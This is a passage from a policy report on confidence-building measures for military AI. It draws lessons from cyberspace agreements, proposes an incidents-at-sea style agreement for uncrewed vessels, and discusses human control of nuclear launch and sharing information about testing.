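| UN directory of contacts | 92 states at the launch in May 2024 | Ping test in 2024, simulation in 2025 | Unproven |
| OSCE consultations | 57 states, 2013 | Exercises in 2024 and 2025; no real case by December 2025 | Unproven |
| US–Russia links | 2013 | Warning over election interference, October 2016 | Message delivered; influence on Russia unproven |
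| US–China understanding | 2015 | Break-ins fell, but from mid-2014 | Partial and temporary at best |

The effect of a CBM is hard to prove because success means a conflict did not happen. Pleil notes that no false-flag cyber operation, in which one attacker imitates another, has yet led to escalation. CBMs may have contributed to this, but governments may simply be reluctant to fight over hacking and would have stayed calm anyway.

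### Two readings of the record

People who have worked on both subjects disagree about how useful the cyber record is for AI.

Kerstin Vignard, who led UNIDIR's support for the UN cyber negotiations, was hopeful in the discussion published as CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021). She advised starting with the norms, CBMs and law that states had already accepted for digital technologies, instead of looking for a new international arrangement. One of her examples was the legal review of new weapons required by a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The protocol also covers new "means and methods" of warfare, and she wanted states to apply that phrase more widely, since it could include AI that is not itself a weapon, such as software for planning an attack. This is one way to cope with the breadth of AI, because reviewers would ask how an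 army will use a system and would not need to decide whether it is a weapon.

UNIDIR staff compared CBMs for cyberspace, outer space, nuclear weapons and biological weapons at an internal workshop and found lessons in all four fields, some of them discouraging. Outsiders can see little in cyberspace, so CBMs there depend on what states choose to report about themselves. Puscas, who summarised the workshop, was more cautious than Vignard about borrowing from other fields. She thought existing CBMs might be of limited use as templates for AI, or even unsuitable, because AI is complex, scales up easily and has uses in many domains.

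Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre had a lower opinion of the cyber record. In the 2021 CNAS paper on AI and international stability, they argued that norms for cyberspace had been limited because states lacked agreed definitions and some wanted to avoid limits on their behaviour. The United States, China and Russia had no clear shared interest in what the rules should be. Several rival talks on codes of conduct had also produced little.

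Their objection does not rule out CBMs for broad technologies. At the same CNAS panel as Vignard, Horowitz doubted that formal arms control would work for AI, but thought that openness, common standards and rules of the road could reduce the risks. In *Confidence Building Measures for the Cyber Domain* (2018), Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan had likewise treated CBMs as a way to reduce the risk of unintended escalation in cyberspace.

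Horowitz and Scharre were writing before states agreed on the UN directory. States launched it without a common glossary, which suggests that missing definitions mattered less than Horowitz and Scharre thought. The point about interests has held up better. Every government can see some benefit in having a telephone number for its rivals, but far fewer wanted to disclose their capabilities, and proposals for such disclosure failed.

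The six lessons that people most often draw from cyberspace depend on conditions that military AI may or may not share.

### Begin with terminology

In 2013 the OSCE's members noted that their lack of agreed terms could cause misunderstandings. Each agreed to send the others a list of the terms it used, with explanations, and they hoped to produce a common glossary later. At the UN, Iran, Kazakhstan and others proposed a glossary several times, but opponents said it would take too long and probably fail. The outcome was an invitation for states to share their own understanding of technical terms.

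The states in the UN talks built the directory while they were still arguing about terminology. This was possible because engineers in different countries already shared a working vocabulary. A response team in Brazil and one in Japan mean much the same thing by "malware", even if their diplomats disagree about what "information security" covers.

AI engineers also have a working vocabulary for how a model is built and tested, but neither they nor military officers agree on terms like "autonomy" and "human control", which matter most between armies. Exchanging national lists of terms would take little effort and would at least show where the differences lie. The lists would need regular revision. Participants at UNIDIR's workshop repeatedly complained that the forms used under the Biological Weapons Convention risked being outdated by changes in science, and AI is changing faster than most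 of biology.

### Build contact networks before a crisis

When diplomats took up cyber CBMs, the engineers whom states would call during an incident were already at work. The first computer emergency response team was set up in 1988, after a self-copying program disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. By 1990 such teams had an international association. In 2015 the UN experts recommended that states not attack one another's response teams or use their own to attack others. The directory added diplomats to a network that engineers had run for decades.

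These teams also have a fairly clear idea of what counts as an incident: someone has broken into a network, stolen data or stopped a service. The victim has records of what happened on its machines and can send them to a team abroad. States still disagree about how serious an incident must be to count as an armed attack, but they can ask for technical help without settling that question.

Military AI largely lacks both the teams and a clear idea of what counts as an incident. Suppose an uncrewed boat fires on another country's patrol vessel. The victim cannot tell whether a commander ordered the shots, a sensor failed, somebody jammed the controls or a model misread the scene, and may not know that AI was involved. Horowitz and Scharre pointed out that the victim would have to guess whether the attack was a deliberate signal or an accident. The boat's owner might not know either until engineers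 had examined its records, which could take days.

When AI software is not part of a physical machine, it may be unclear whether an incident has even occurred. If a general moves his troops because a program produced a bad forecast, the neighbouring state sees only the troops. The breadth of AI adds to this problem, because the incidents on a list covering forecasting, targeting, navigation and supply would have little in common beyond the word "AI".

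States could start with the channels their armed forces already have. The American warning of 2016 reached its recipient through a channel built for notices about missiles, and a question about a drone could be sent the same way. It would be harder to staff the other end with someone who understands the AI system, has access to its records and is allowed to discuss them with a rival. Governments would have to choose and train those people in advance.

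At UNIDIR's May 2024 workshop for states, some delegates suggested that states report incidents to one another or have a way to signal that a system was behaving unexpectedly. The signal is useful because a state could send it before it knew the cause. The AI incident channel that the United States announced with China in September 2026 could eventually carry such messages. The UN directory took eleven years, so states have good reason to begin before they agree on a definition.

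### Regulate conduct, not tools

In their 2015 understanding, the United States and China agreed not to use hacking to steal trade secrets for their companies. The understanding did not restrict any kind of software, so both governments could keep the programs they used for spying. Because the rule concerned the purpose of a theft, nobody had to define a cyberweapon. Investigators could look at what the hackers took and who might profit from it.

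Rules of this kind still depend on states' willingness to keep them. In July 2015 the UN experts, including one from Russia, recommended that states not damage critical infrastructure that serves the public. That December hackers cut off electricity to part of Ukraine. The United States charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack in 2020. Other governments could see at once that someone had broken the rule, but publicly establishing who had done it took nearly five years.

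Rules on AI that controls a machine would be easier to enforce than rules on hacking. If a drone breaks a rule about where it may fly by crossing a border, the neighbour can often work out who sent it. Rules on AI that only advises a commander would be at least as hard to enforce as rules on hacking, because outsiders see only what the army did.

The other half of the lesson, that confidence-building measures should not cover capabilities, is too pessimistic for AI. Cyber negotiators gave up on covering them because they had nothing to count. With AI, states could at least declare their largest data centres, and other states could partly check those declarations.

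### Include firms

Private companies own and run much of the internet, so they often detect an attack before any government does, and they publish what they find. FireEye's report made it possible to compare the 2015 understanding with the actual number of break-ins, using evidence that came from neither government.

Governments have been cautious about giving companies a formal role. The eighth UN measure encourages partnerships with companies, but China and the United States were among the states that reacted warily to specific proposals, such as a separate list of private-sector contacts. Russia insisted that states remain in charge. Puscas reports that many of the engineers who deal with cyber incidents were unenthusiastic for a different reason, because they thought the diplomats were renaming technical standards that already existed.

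With AI, it should be easier to involve the right companies, because so few build the leading models. Some of their staff have already taken part in discussions of CBMs. Sarah Shoker, for example, helped to organise a workshop on CBMs for AI while she was at OpenAI, and she and her colleagues published the proceedings in 2023. The companies know how their models were tested and where their data centres are, and could help states describe both.

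They would be much less help after a battlefield incident. A security company can study an attack because it happened on a customer's network, but the developer of a language model may have no access to the classified system where an army runs it. No independent industry investigates military AI failures as FireEye investigated hackers, and armies would be unlikely to give one access.

### Accept voluntary measures

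All the multilateral cyber CBMs are voluntary. In the UN talks, states repeatedly made this a condition, along with respect for their sovereignty. They would probably have agreed to very little otherwise.

Voluntary promises can still have some effect. The participants in UNIDIR's comparison noticed that when a state suddenly abandoned a decades-old practice, such as reporting on its nuclear activities, other governments reacted sternly because they had come to expect compliance even without a legal duty. A new measure on AI would lack that history. A government that dropped it after a year might face little reaction, so the measure would be weakest in its early years.

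Vignard argued in 2021 that states should not wait for AI agreements to become verifiable, because that would take years. Horowitz agreed that an unverified promise to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons could be worthwhile. He compared it to the ban on biological weapons, which helped create a strong norm, though he admitted that the ban's lack of verification had perhaps made violations more likely.

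The breadth of AI makes little difference to voluntary measures, because a state can promise to answer questions about its drones without defining AI or opening its data centres. Such measures suit AI for the same reason they suited cyberspace but, as in cyberspace, they will do little to reassure states that fear the worst of each other.

### Work through regions

Regional bodies acted well before the UN. The OSCE's states agreed to nominate contacts in 2013, nine years before the UN's members agreed to create a directory, and negotiators in New York drew on that experience. By Dominioni's count, speakers in the UN sessions on confidence-building measures mentioned the OSCE 81 times, the Southeast Asian group ASEAN 72 times and the Organization of American States 65 times.

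Pleil gives several reasons for the regions' success. Neighbours often face the same threats, and a regional secretariat knows the officials in each capital. Regional bodies can also use channels they set up for other purposes. The OSCE had decades of experience with military CBMs before it began working on cyber CBMs.

At UNIDIR's workshop in May 2024, delegates agreed that regional CBMs had worked well for cyberspace, but some doubted that states should take the same approach to AI. They feared that each region would develop its own idea of the risks, and that it would be "impossible" to turn these into a common understanding later.

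A more serious problem is that the two leading AI powers are on different continents. China does not belong to the OSCE, and the United States does not belong to the Asian conference that Pleil studied. China, the United States and Russia all take part in the ASEAN Regional Forum. But the forum works by consensus, and Horowitz and Scharre thought this made it hard to turn talk into policy on disputed questions. Its cyber measures have mostly produced workshops. Regional bodies could help neighbours who worry about each other's drones, but they are unlikely to do much for the United States and China, which would have to deal with each other directly or through the UN.

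### Which lessons transfer

| Lesson from cyberspace | What made it work there | Does military AI have it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin with terminology | Engineers already shared working terms; states exchanged lists and never agreed a glossary | Only for building and testing models; "autonomy" remains disputed | Transfers in part: exchange lists, but do not wait for a glossary |
| Build contact networks before a crisis | Response teams since 1988 and a fairly clear idea of an incident | Largely lacks both, though military hotlines exist | Transfers in part |
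| Regulate conduct | States could describe a forbidden act without defining a weapon | Yes for drones and other machines; no for software that advises commanders | Transfers for machines, fails for advisory software |
| Leave capabilities out | Nothing to count or inspect | Large data centres and advanced chips are partly checkable | Fails: AI allows somewhat more |
| Include firms | Companies ran the networks, saw the attacks and published evidence | Few leading developers, but they may not see military use | Transfers in part |
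| Accept voluntary measures | States refused anything intrusive or binding | Yes, with the same limits on reassurance | Transfers |
| Work through regions | Neighbours with shared threats and existing institutions | Yes for neighbours; weak for the United States and China | Transfers for neighbours, mostly fails for the leading powers |

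## Can rules about what military systems do avoid the problem?

A state can enforce a rule against drones crossing its border without defining AI or reading a drone's code, because it can see the crossing whether a pilot or software was steering. States can also write a rule for a single mission, such as launching nuclear weapons, without restricting other uses of AI. The main proposal for rules of conduct borrows from a Cold War agreement between two navies.

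### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

American and Soviet ships and aircraft repeatedly harassed each other in the 1960s. After a series of incidents in the Sea of Japan, Washington proposed talks in the spring of 1968. Moscow accepted in November 1970, and the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement at their summit in May 1972. The negotiators needed only two sessions of nine days each. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this to the naval staffs, who treated the talks as a practical matter and kept them away from politicians and the press.

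The agreement regulates how the two sides' ships behave near each other outside territorial waters, but does not limit how many ships either side may have or how it may arm them. Ships must follow the ordinary international rules for preventing collisions and must not get in the way of the other side's formations. A ship watching another must keep far enough away to avoid "embarrassing or endangering" it, according to the text quoted by the Federation of American Scientists.

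The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to American commanders, lists what the agreement forbids. Crews may not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side, endanger it by firing flares towards it, shine searchlights into a bridge or cockpit, cause injury or damage with lasers, or deliberately interfere with communications.

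Crews also share a code of signals, which they can send by flag, flashing light or radio. A crew sends "SL2" to ask another ship for its course, its speed and how it intends to pass. "RT9" followed by a 6 means that the sender will cross behind the other ship at a distance of 600 metres. A crew can reply that it has understood a signal, or that it has received but not understood it. A crew can also signal that it is testing its guns, but it still may not point them at the other side.

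If a commander thinks the Russians have broken a rule, the head of the US Navy can raise the matter with the Russian naval attaché soon afterwards. The two navies treat this as a professional conversation, separate from any diplomatic protest. A full written report follows within 15 working days. According to the instruction, video is the most convincing evidence, preferably with part of the filming ship in the foreground to give perspective. A ship's wake can also show how it has been turning. The two sides discuss these cases at an annual review. At the first review, in 1973, they extended some of the protection to civilian ships.

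The U.S. Navy credits the agreement with greatly reducing friction between the two fleets, but Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, thinks it lowered the risk of accidental conflict only mildly. Incidents continued. The Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022) describes six violations that the United States alleged over eight days in April 1980, while an American ship was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. After two more, the head of the U.S. Navy considered postponing that year's review. In 2016, two Russian attack aircraft flew low and close past an American destroyer in the Baltic, according to a U.S. Naval Institute article on updating the agreement.

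Other governments still thought the arrangement was worth having. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members, including the United States, that signed such an arrangement with Moscow.

### A version for uncrewed vehicles

In a 2021 CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" because they worried that autonomous systems lack human judgement. A captain can follow an order to defend the country's claims without starting a war, and can disregard guidance that no longer makes sense. An autonomous boat does what its programmers specified, and nobody can call it back if the radio link fails. A rival watching the boat cannot tell whether anyone intended what it did.

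Horowitz and Scharre also drew on prize law, which European states developed from the twelfth century. Warships and privateers spent long periods out of contact with their governments, so prize law set out which ships they could attack, how to mark their own and how to treat captured crews. Horowitz and Scharre wanted similar shared expectations for machines that operate out of contact. The agreement they proposed could also include notice of deployments in disputed areas, consultations between armed forces, and perhaps a hotline for incidents in progress.

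Such encounters are becoming more likely. UNIDIR's *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare* (2025) identified 60 programmes to develop uncrewed vessels in 17 countries, and incidents involving such vessels have increased notably since 2023. Almost half of the vessels it reviewed can carry weapons.

Parts of the existing law of the sea assume that a ship has people on board. Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* gives the examples of keeping a look-out and helping people in danger at sea. Horowitz and Scharre left the details of their agreement open, so the last column of this table is only a sketch of how negotiators might adapt the 1972 rules:

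| Purpose | What the 1972 agreement asks of a crew | A possible equivalent for an uncrewed vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions | Stay well clear and do not hinder formations | Keep a fixed minimum distance |
| Avoid threatening gestures | Do not aim weapons at the other side | Keep guns pointing fore and aft unless attacked |
| Show intentions | Signal by flag, light or radio | Send and answer the same signals automatically |
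| Deal with confusion | Reply that the signal was not understood | Slow down, turn away and alert a control centre |
| Settle complaints | Contact the attaché, supply video, discuss at the review | The same, with stored sensor records and a control centre that answers calls |

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, adopted a safety code for autonomous commercial ships (IMO, 2026). Governments spent nearly a decade negotiating the code, and it is not yet mandatory (Friedman, 2026). A code for armed vessels might take at least as long, although two navies negotiating only with each other could move faster.

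### Why conduct is easier to check than code

A foreign navy can measure how close a patrol boat came, how fast it was going and where its gun was pointing, even though it cannot read the boat's software. CNAS names this as one benefit of rules on behaviour. Checking compliance also reveals little that a rival could not already see, so the transparency-security trade-off hardly arises.

Underwater vessels are harder to watch. The 1972 agreement covers submarines only while they are on the surface, and a similar agreement would probably not cover uncrewed submarines for most of the time they operate. Laurel Baker (2025), in *Caught in the Undertow*, expects uncrewed vessels to become smaller and stealthier, which would make even some surface craft difficult to track.

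Past behaviour is also a weaker guide to what software will do than to what a crew will do. A navy can update every boat overnight, so a boat that kept its distance in May might not in June. One faulty update could make a whole fleet break the same rule on the same day. The navy could correct the fault just as quickly, but only if it found out in time. This is a good reason to have a control centre that answers calls.

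### One encounter, with and without rules

Suppose countries A and B both send uncrewed patrol boats, each with a small gun, into waters outside anyone's territorial sea. One night A's boat is moving at 8 knots. B's boat appears three nautical miles behind it and heads straight for it at 26 knots. It is gaining at 18 knots, so it will catch up in ten minutes.

Without agreed rules, A's operators on shore have a radar track and a poor image of an armed boat. The boat may be attacking, coming for a closer look or steering on faulty data, and the operators do not know whether anyone in B chose its course. They can call it on the radio, but B has never promised that anyone will be listening. If they turn their own boat away, B's software may classify the turn as evasion and follow. They have a few minutes to decide whether to let their boat fire first.

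Now suppose the two countries have agreed that their boats will answer signals within a minute, stay at least 500 metres apart, keep their guns pointing fore and aft, and never fire first. The encounter could then go like this:

1. A's boat automatically sends SL2, asking for the other boat's course, speed and passing intention.
2. B's boat answers that it will come up on the left side to a distance of 600 metres.
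3. A's operators follow it on radar and see that it keeps to 600 metres, with its gun pointing forward.
4. If no answer comes within the minute, A's boat slows down and turns away, and A's control centre calls B's. An officer there might reply that the link has failed and that the boat will turn for home at a certain point. A can watch whether it does.

A's operators never learn how much of this a person decided, and they do not need to. If B's boat ignores the signal and comes within 500 metres, they still cannot be sure that B meant it to. But its silence is informative because B had promised an answer. Without the agreement, a boat might ignore a radio call simply because nobody was monitoring the radio.

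The rule against firing first is harder for software than it sounds. Horowitz and Scharre suggested that a state could announce, even without an agreement, that its autonomous vehicles will fire back if anyone fires at them. If every state did the same and none fired first, the result could be stable. However, this depends on software that recognises gunfire correctly. Suppose each boat mistakes something harmless, such as a flare, for a shot once in 10,000 encounters, and there are 1,000 encounters a year between two such boats. The chance that at least one boat "returns" fire that nobody opened is:

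1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^2,000 ≈ 18 per cent a year

Judging by these numbers, which are invented, an agreement should probably require a person's approval before an uncrewed boat returns fire, at least in peacetime. The boat has no crew to protect, so its owner can accept the risk of losing it while someone decides.

### States that want the ambiguity

The example above assumes that both countries want to avoid a fight. Baker studies states that use uncrewed vessels to gain an advantage short of open conflict. The vessels are cheap and put no sailors at risk. Their owner can also swap the equipment on board, so the same vessel might survey the seabed one week and interfere with a rival the next. Baker doubts that states even agree on what behaviour is acceptable at sea in peacetime.

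A state of this kind benefits when a rival can't tell a malfunction from a provocation, and clear rules would take away the excuse of a malfunction. It might refuse to sign them, or sign and then blame its software for each violation. The annual review would help in the second case, since other states would soon stop believing a navy that reported the same malfunction every year.

The rules would probably collapse in wartime. CNAS gives the example of First World War submarines, which had to surface to obey prize law. Their targets could sink them there, so the belligerents abandoned the rules for unrestricted attacks. An uncrewed boat that must announce itself before approaching would be at a similar disadvantage. A peacetime agreement could still be useful if it prevented an accident that would otherwise start a war.

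### What became of the proposal

In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, had called for CBMs with the United States that would include military AI, and he too cited the 1972 agreement. But no such agreement followed the 2021 paper. When Horowitz returned to the idea in 2026, after two years as a Pentagon official, he still described it as something states might negotiate. He suggested building on the talks between the United States and China about incidents at sea, which have been held on and off while incidents have continued.

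His later version puts more weight on sharing information. It would create a forum where states tell each other when they deploy military systems that use machine learning, and encourage them to warn their rivals when something has gone wrong. He adds that AI will be part of nearly all military systems in some form. This brings back the problem that rules of conduct were supposed to avoid, because a navy that had to report every system that uses machine learning would soon have to report almost all of its systems. Negotiators could instead tie the notices to something visible, such as any uncrewed vessel above a certain length.

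### Marking autonomous systems

Horowitz and Scharre also considered whether states could use paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts to show how autonomous their vehicles are. Armed forces already signal to each other in similar ways. A fighter pilot may tip a wing to show the missiles underneath, and the other pilot believes the signal because the missiles are visible.

A light that means "autonomous" offers no such proof, since the owner can switch it on or off whatever the software is doing. If other ships give autonomous boats more room, every navy will want its boats to look autonomous. A navy planning to harass a rival might also turn on the light to prepare an excuse. If enough states used the light deceptively, other ships could no longer rely on it to identify autonomous boats.

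Even honest marks could mislead. Many vehicles have several modes, and an operator might take over the steering while software continues to control the gun. Horowitz and Scharre point out that operators have sometimes caused accidents because they misunderstood how autonomous their own systems were. A foreign crew would know far less about those systems. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal people trust but misunderstand can be at least as dangerous as no signal.

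Marks that identify the owner would be more reliable. The U.S. Navy's auxiliary ships, for example, carry blue and gold bands on their funnels, which show who owns them without revealing how they work. An uncrewed boat could broadcast its nationality and the number of its control centre. Its owner would usually want this known, if only to stop others from seizing it as abandoned property.

### Areas closed to autonomous systems

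States could also agree to keep autonomous systems out of certain places, such as demilitarised zones, civilian air routes, or waters that two countries both claim. Observers could easily check whether a boat was inside such an area, but not whether it was autonomous, because from a distance a boat that steers itself looks just like one with a remote operator. Banning all uncrewed boats from the area would remove the need to tell them apart, but it would also exclude some that raise no concerns.

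The politics are more difficult because states usually disagree about who owns the places where an incident would be most dangerous, and a government may fear that withdrawing its boats would weaken its claim. CNAS therefore thinks closed areas would work best where the states already accept that a dispute exists and have other arrangements to keep their forces apart.

A milder version has a precedent in the agreement on dangerous military activities that the American and Soviet military chiefs signed in 1989. It was modelled on the naval agreement but also covered land and territorial waters. It provides for "Special Caution Areas", in which neither side may hamper the other's operations in a hazardous way. States could keep their autonomous boats in such an area but make them go slower, stay further apart or remain under a person's direct control. The other side could see the boats' speed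 and spacing, but it would have to trust that a person was controlling them.

Horowitz's 2026 article does not discuss marking or closed areas. Closed areas look more promising than marking, because two neighbouring states could agree to keep all uncrewed boats out of a small stretch of water for a trial year without settling who owns it.

### Human control of nuclear launch

A promise that people will always decide whether to launch nuclear weapons covers a single decision, so states do not have to agree on what AI is or what else it may do. The promise would rule out any automatic trigger, including a "dead hand", a system that retaliates by itself after an attack has killed the country's leaders. But other states cannot see how a state makes this decision, whereas they can see how far one boat stays from another.

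The Soviet Union built something close to this, called Perimeter, though accounts of the system differ and it is uncertain whether the Soviet military ever fully deployed it. According to most accounts that Horowitz cites, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack, it would first try to reach the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would give local commanders launch authority and send up rockets to transmit the order.

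Dead hands could make a government less likely to launch on a false warning. A government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders may doubt that anyone would be left to order retaliation, so during a crisis it might launch on an uncertain warning. If it were confident that retaliation would follow automatically, it could wait to see whether the warning was real. CNAS accepts that a ban on dead hands could therefore make some crises more dangerous.

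The argument against automatic retaliation systems is that machines fail. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the warning was an error and reported a malfunction. In a fully automatic system, nobody would have been there to doubt it. A leader who wants to wait can also get much of the same assurance from submarines that would survive an attack, without handing the decision to a machine. Most nuclear-armed states also seem reluctant to give up control. When a reporter raised the idea of an American dead hand in 2019, the general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre rejected it.

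### Why cheating matters less here

If a state secretly keeps extra warheads, its rival may face a stronger enemy than it planned for. A secret dead hand, which launches nuclear weapons automatically, would affect the rival much less, because the rival still has all its weapons and had its own reasons for keeping people in charge of them. Horowitz and Scharre expect that most states would sign a promise to keep people in charge only if it matched what they already did, so most would have nothing to gain from breaking it.

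Coe and Vaynman's condition for a deal leads to the same result. If a state does not want to automate its launches, its gain from cheating, *G*, is close to zero, so the temptation to cheat, δλG − k, is negative. The deal then holds even if the chance of detection, *τ*, is zero.

By contrast, a state that fears for its leaders' survival might sign the agreement and secretly keep its dead hand. A secret system cannot deter anyone, but the state would still be assured of retaliation if its leaders were killed. Everyone else would still face the risk of a malfunction. That risk would have existed without the agreement, but the promise might make other governments less alert to it.

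Horowitz expects automation to be most tempting to countries that doubt their nuclear forces would survive a first strike, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan. These countries would also be the least willing to promise human control. The United States and China probably gave up little when their leaders jointly endorsed that principle in 2024.

In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre proposed a second nuclear rule, a ban on uncrewed submarines and aircraft that carry nuclear weapons and return to base. They knew of no state that had deployed one at the time, which would make the ban easier to accept. The ban would not cover missiles or torpedoes, which make a one-way trip. It might therefore not apply to the best-known case, Russia's Poseidon, which Horowitz describes as more a torpedo than a vessel. Some people doubt that Poseidon exists.

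### What happens before the order

A government can keep its promise of human control and still let software shape its decisions. Suppose one AI system searches satellite data for missile launches, a second estimates where the missiles will land, and a third recommends a response, which a president then has a few minutes to approve. The president makes the decision, but almost all the information behind it comes from the software.

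People often fail to question automated advice. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people carried out a monitoring task with or without an automated aid. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and those who had it did worse. They missed events that it didn't flag, and they followed its advice even when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

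Early warning makes this tendency especially dangerous, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is one in a million. A warning system never misses an attack, but it gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. An alarm is then 10,000 times as likely on a day with an attack as on a day without one, and Bayes' rule gives:

posterior odds = 1/1,000,000 × 10,000 = 1/100

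About 99 alarms in 100 would be false. An officer who knew only that the system was right on 99.99 per cent of ordinary days could easily believe that nearly every alarm was real. In a crisis, an attack would be more likely than one in a million, so an alarm would be more likely to be real, but the officer would also have less time to think about it.

Horowitz does not conclude that AI should stay out of early warning, because faster detection could give leaders more time and software might recognise a false alarm that a tired officer would miss. He expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and eventually about as much as it deserves. Too much trust could turn a false alarm into a war. An officer with too little trust might ignore software that had correctly identified the alarm as false. This is still a theory, and he admits that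 there is hardly any evidence yet about AI in nuclear forces.

AI outside the nuclear forces could also put pressure on nuclear decisions. If it speeds up conventional war, a government may fear losing before it can make a considered choice. It might then plan to launch nuclear weapons as soon as it receives a warning, or let local commanders decide whether to use them, and in both cases people would still be in control.

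States could extend the promise to cover these earlier steps. The 2022 American Nuclear Posture Review, for example, requires a human in the loop for actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. This covers more than the launch, but officials then have to decide which software is critical to informing a president. It could be the program that detects missiles, the one that filters its data, or an office assistant that summarises the morning's intelligence. The breadth of AI therefore matters more as a rule covers steps further from the launch.

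### AI that never meets a rival

Critics could object that rules of conduct deal with the least worrying part of military AI. Armies also use AI to plan operations, analyse intelligence and predict what an enemy will do, and a mistake in any of these tasks could start a war even if no two boats came near each other. Horowitz and Scharre recognised the danger in forecasting, but their remedies were caution and better training, which each state would have to provide for itself and which its rivals could not observe.

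One reply is that a bad forecast does no harm abroad until somebody acts on it. A general may conclude from planning software that a neighbouring country is about to attack, but that country is in danger only once the general moves troops, sends out ships or prepares missiles. Other states can see many of these actions, and older CBMs already cover some of them. The Vienna Document, for example, requires states to give notice of large exercises, whether a person or a program planned them.

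This reply is convincing for accidents between forces that are close together, where a misread manoeuvre can lead to shooting within minutes. It is much less convincing for a deliberate attack based on bad advice. A government that believes it is about to be attacked will not give 42 days' notice of its response, and by the time its rival can observe anything, it may be too late to talk. In 1983 the danger depended on whether an officer believed a warning on a screen, and no rule about how ships or aircraft behave would have helped him decide.

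Rules of conduct may still help indirectly with bad forecasts. Suppose A's software predicts that B will attack within days. If B's boats continue to answer signals, keep their distance and leave their guns pointing forward, A's officers have a reason, independent of the software, to question the prediction. This would not prove the forecast wrong, because B could be behaving normally to hide its plans, but it might persuade someone in A to call B's control centre before the general moves his troops.

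## Can states usefully share information about testing, models and incidents?

Governments could tell each other how they test software that plans operations or forecasts an attack, who approves it and what has gone wrong with it. Rules of conduct between navies show each side how the other's boats behave, but provide no information about such software. The same office may test a drone and a program that plans truck routes, so a defence ministry can accept that AI is broad and describe its testing without deciding which of its programs count as weapons. However, a rival can seldom check the information it receives.

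### Publishing how systems are tested

Test and evaluation is how a military checks that a system works as intended, before and after fielding it. CNAS gives a reason rivals might want to know about each other's testing. If country A thinks country B is rushing untested AI into service, A may cut its own tests short to keep up, and B may then do the same. Good evidence that B tests its systems properly would remove A's reason to hurry.

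A defence ministry could publish, from the least revealing to the most:

- the names of the offices that approve a system;
- the kinds of system that need extra approval;
- the minimum standard a system must meet;
- the methods its engineers use to test for that standard.

The United States already publishes some of its rules for approving autonomous weapons. The January 2023 version of its Directive 3000.09 requires two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve certain autonomous weapons before development, and senior officials to approve them again before fielding. Other states can learn from the directive who must approve these weapons, but not whether any particular weapon passed its tests. CNAS points out that the United States similarly urges other states to carry out strict legal reviews of weapons while keeping its own reviews secret.

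Published procedures can mislead because a ministry may not follow them. Directive 3000.09 itself lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review for urgent military need. Such a need is most likely to arise in a crisis, when a rival would most want to know that the weapons work.

An outline of a state's testing procedure gives away very little, whereas detailed methods could help a rival build more reliable weapons. CNAS therefore suggests that states share the bureaucratic steps and withhold the technical ones. That is sensible, but a list of the offices involved would reassure other states much less than a test result.

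States could go further and agree on common standards for testing. If a navy reported that its boats had met a particular standard, other navies would know what it was claiming, which they would not if it said only that the boats had been "rigorously tested". CNAS suggests building on civilian standards and admits that nobody could enforce or verify the military ones. The breadth of AI limits how useful such standards would be. Engineers could write a precise standard for collision avoidance at sea, but a standard for all military AI would have to be so general that nearly any test would satisfy it.

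Public commitments to testing can make rivals a little safer even if the rivals don't believe them. CNAS expects officials who want more testing to cite such commitments when arguing with colleagues who want to move faster.

### Joint research and unofficial dialogues

In joint civilian research on AI safety, universities and institutes exchange methods and results. Each side learns how to make AI more reliable, but very little about the other's armed forces. CNAS recommends choosing the topics carefully, because the results could also improve weapons.

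Participants in a 2023 workshop, described below, worried less about this. They thought safety and performance research were separate enough that rivals could share only the safety research. AI companies already publish safety tests without revealing how they make their models more capable. Safety is easy to separate from performance in a chatbot that refuses to explain how to build a bomb, but hard to separate in a model that identifies targets, because reliability is a large part of that model's performance.

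Experts can also meet without representing their governments, in what diplomats call Track II dialogues. They exchange opinions and drafts, and each side learns which risks the other's experts take seriously. CNAS notes that the talks are low-risk because they are not binding, which also limits what they can achieve. Some participants may later join their governments and bring what they learned. A government could mistake an expert's personal view for official policy, but CNAS thinks this does little harm because everyone knows the experts are not officials.

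The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run such a dialogue on AI and security since 2019, and its participants have worked on a glossary of AI terms. The American and Chinese definitions of an autonomous weapon show why a glossary is needed. The US Directive 3000.09 covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, China proposed a much narrower definition, which includes only weapons that nobody can stop once they have started. A drone that selects and attacks targets on its own but can be switched off would meet the American definition but not the Chinese one. An American who did not know this could badly misread a Chinese promise not to use autonomous weapons.

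A glossary reveals no secrets and does not require either side to change its definitions, but it cannot show whether a government uses the terms the same way in its classified orders.

Scientists have held their own talks. In March 2024 a group that included Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China signed a statement in Beijing on "red lines" that AI should not cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. The signatories did not represent their governments.

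### The 2023 workshop on foundation models

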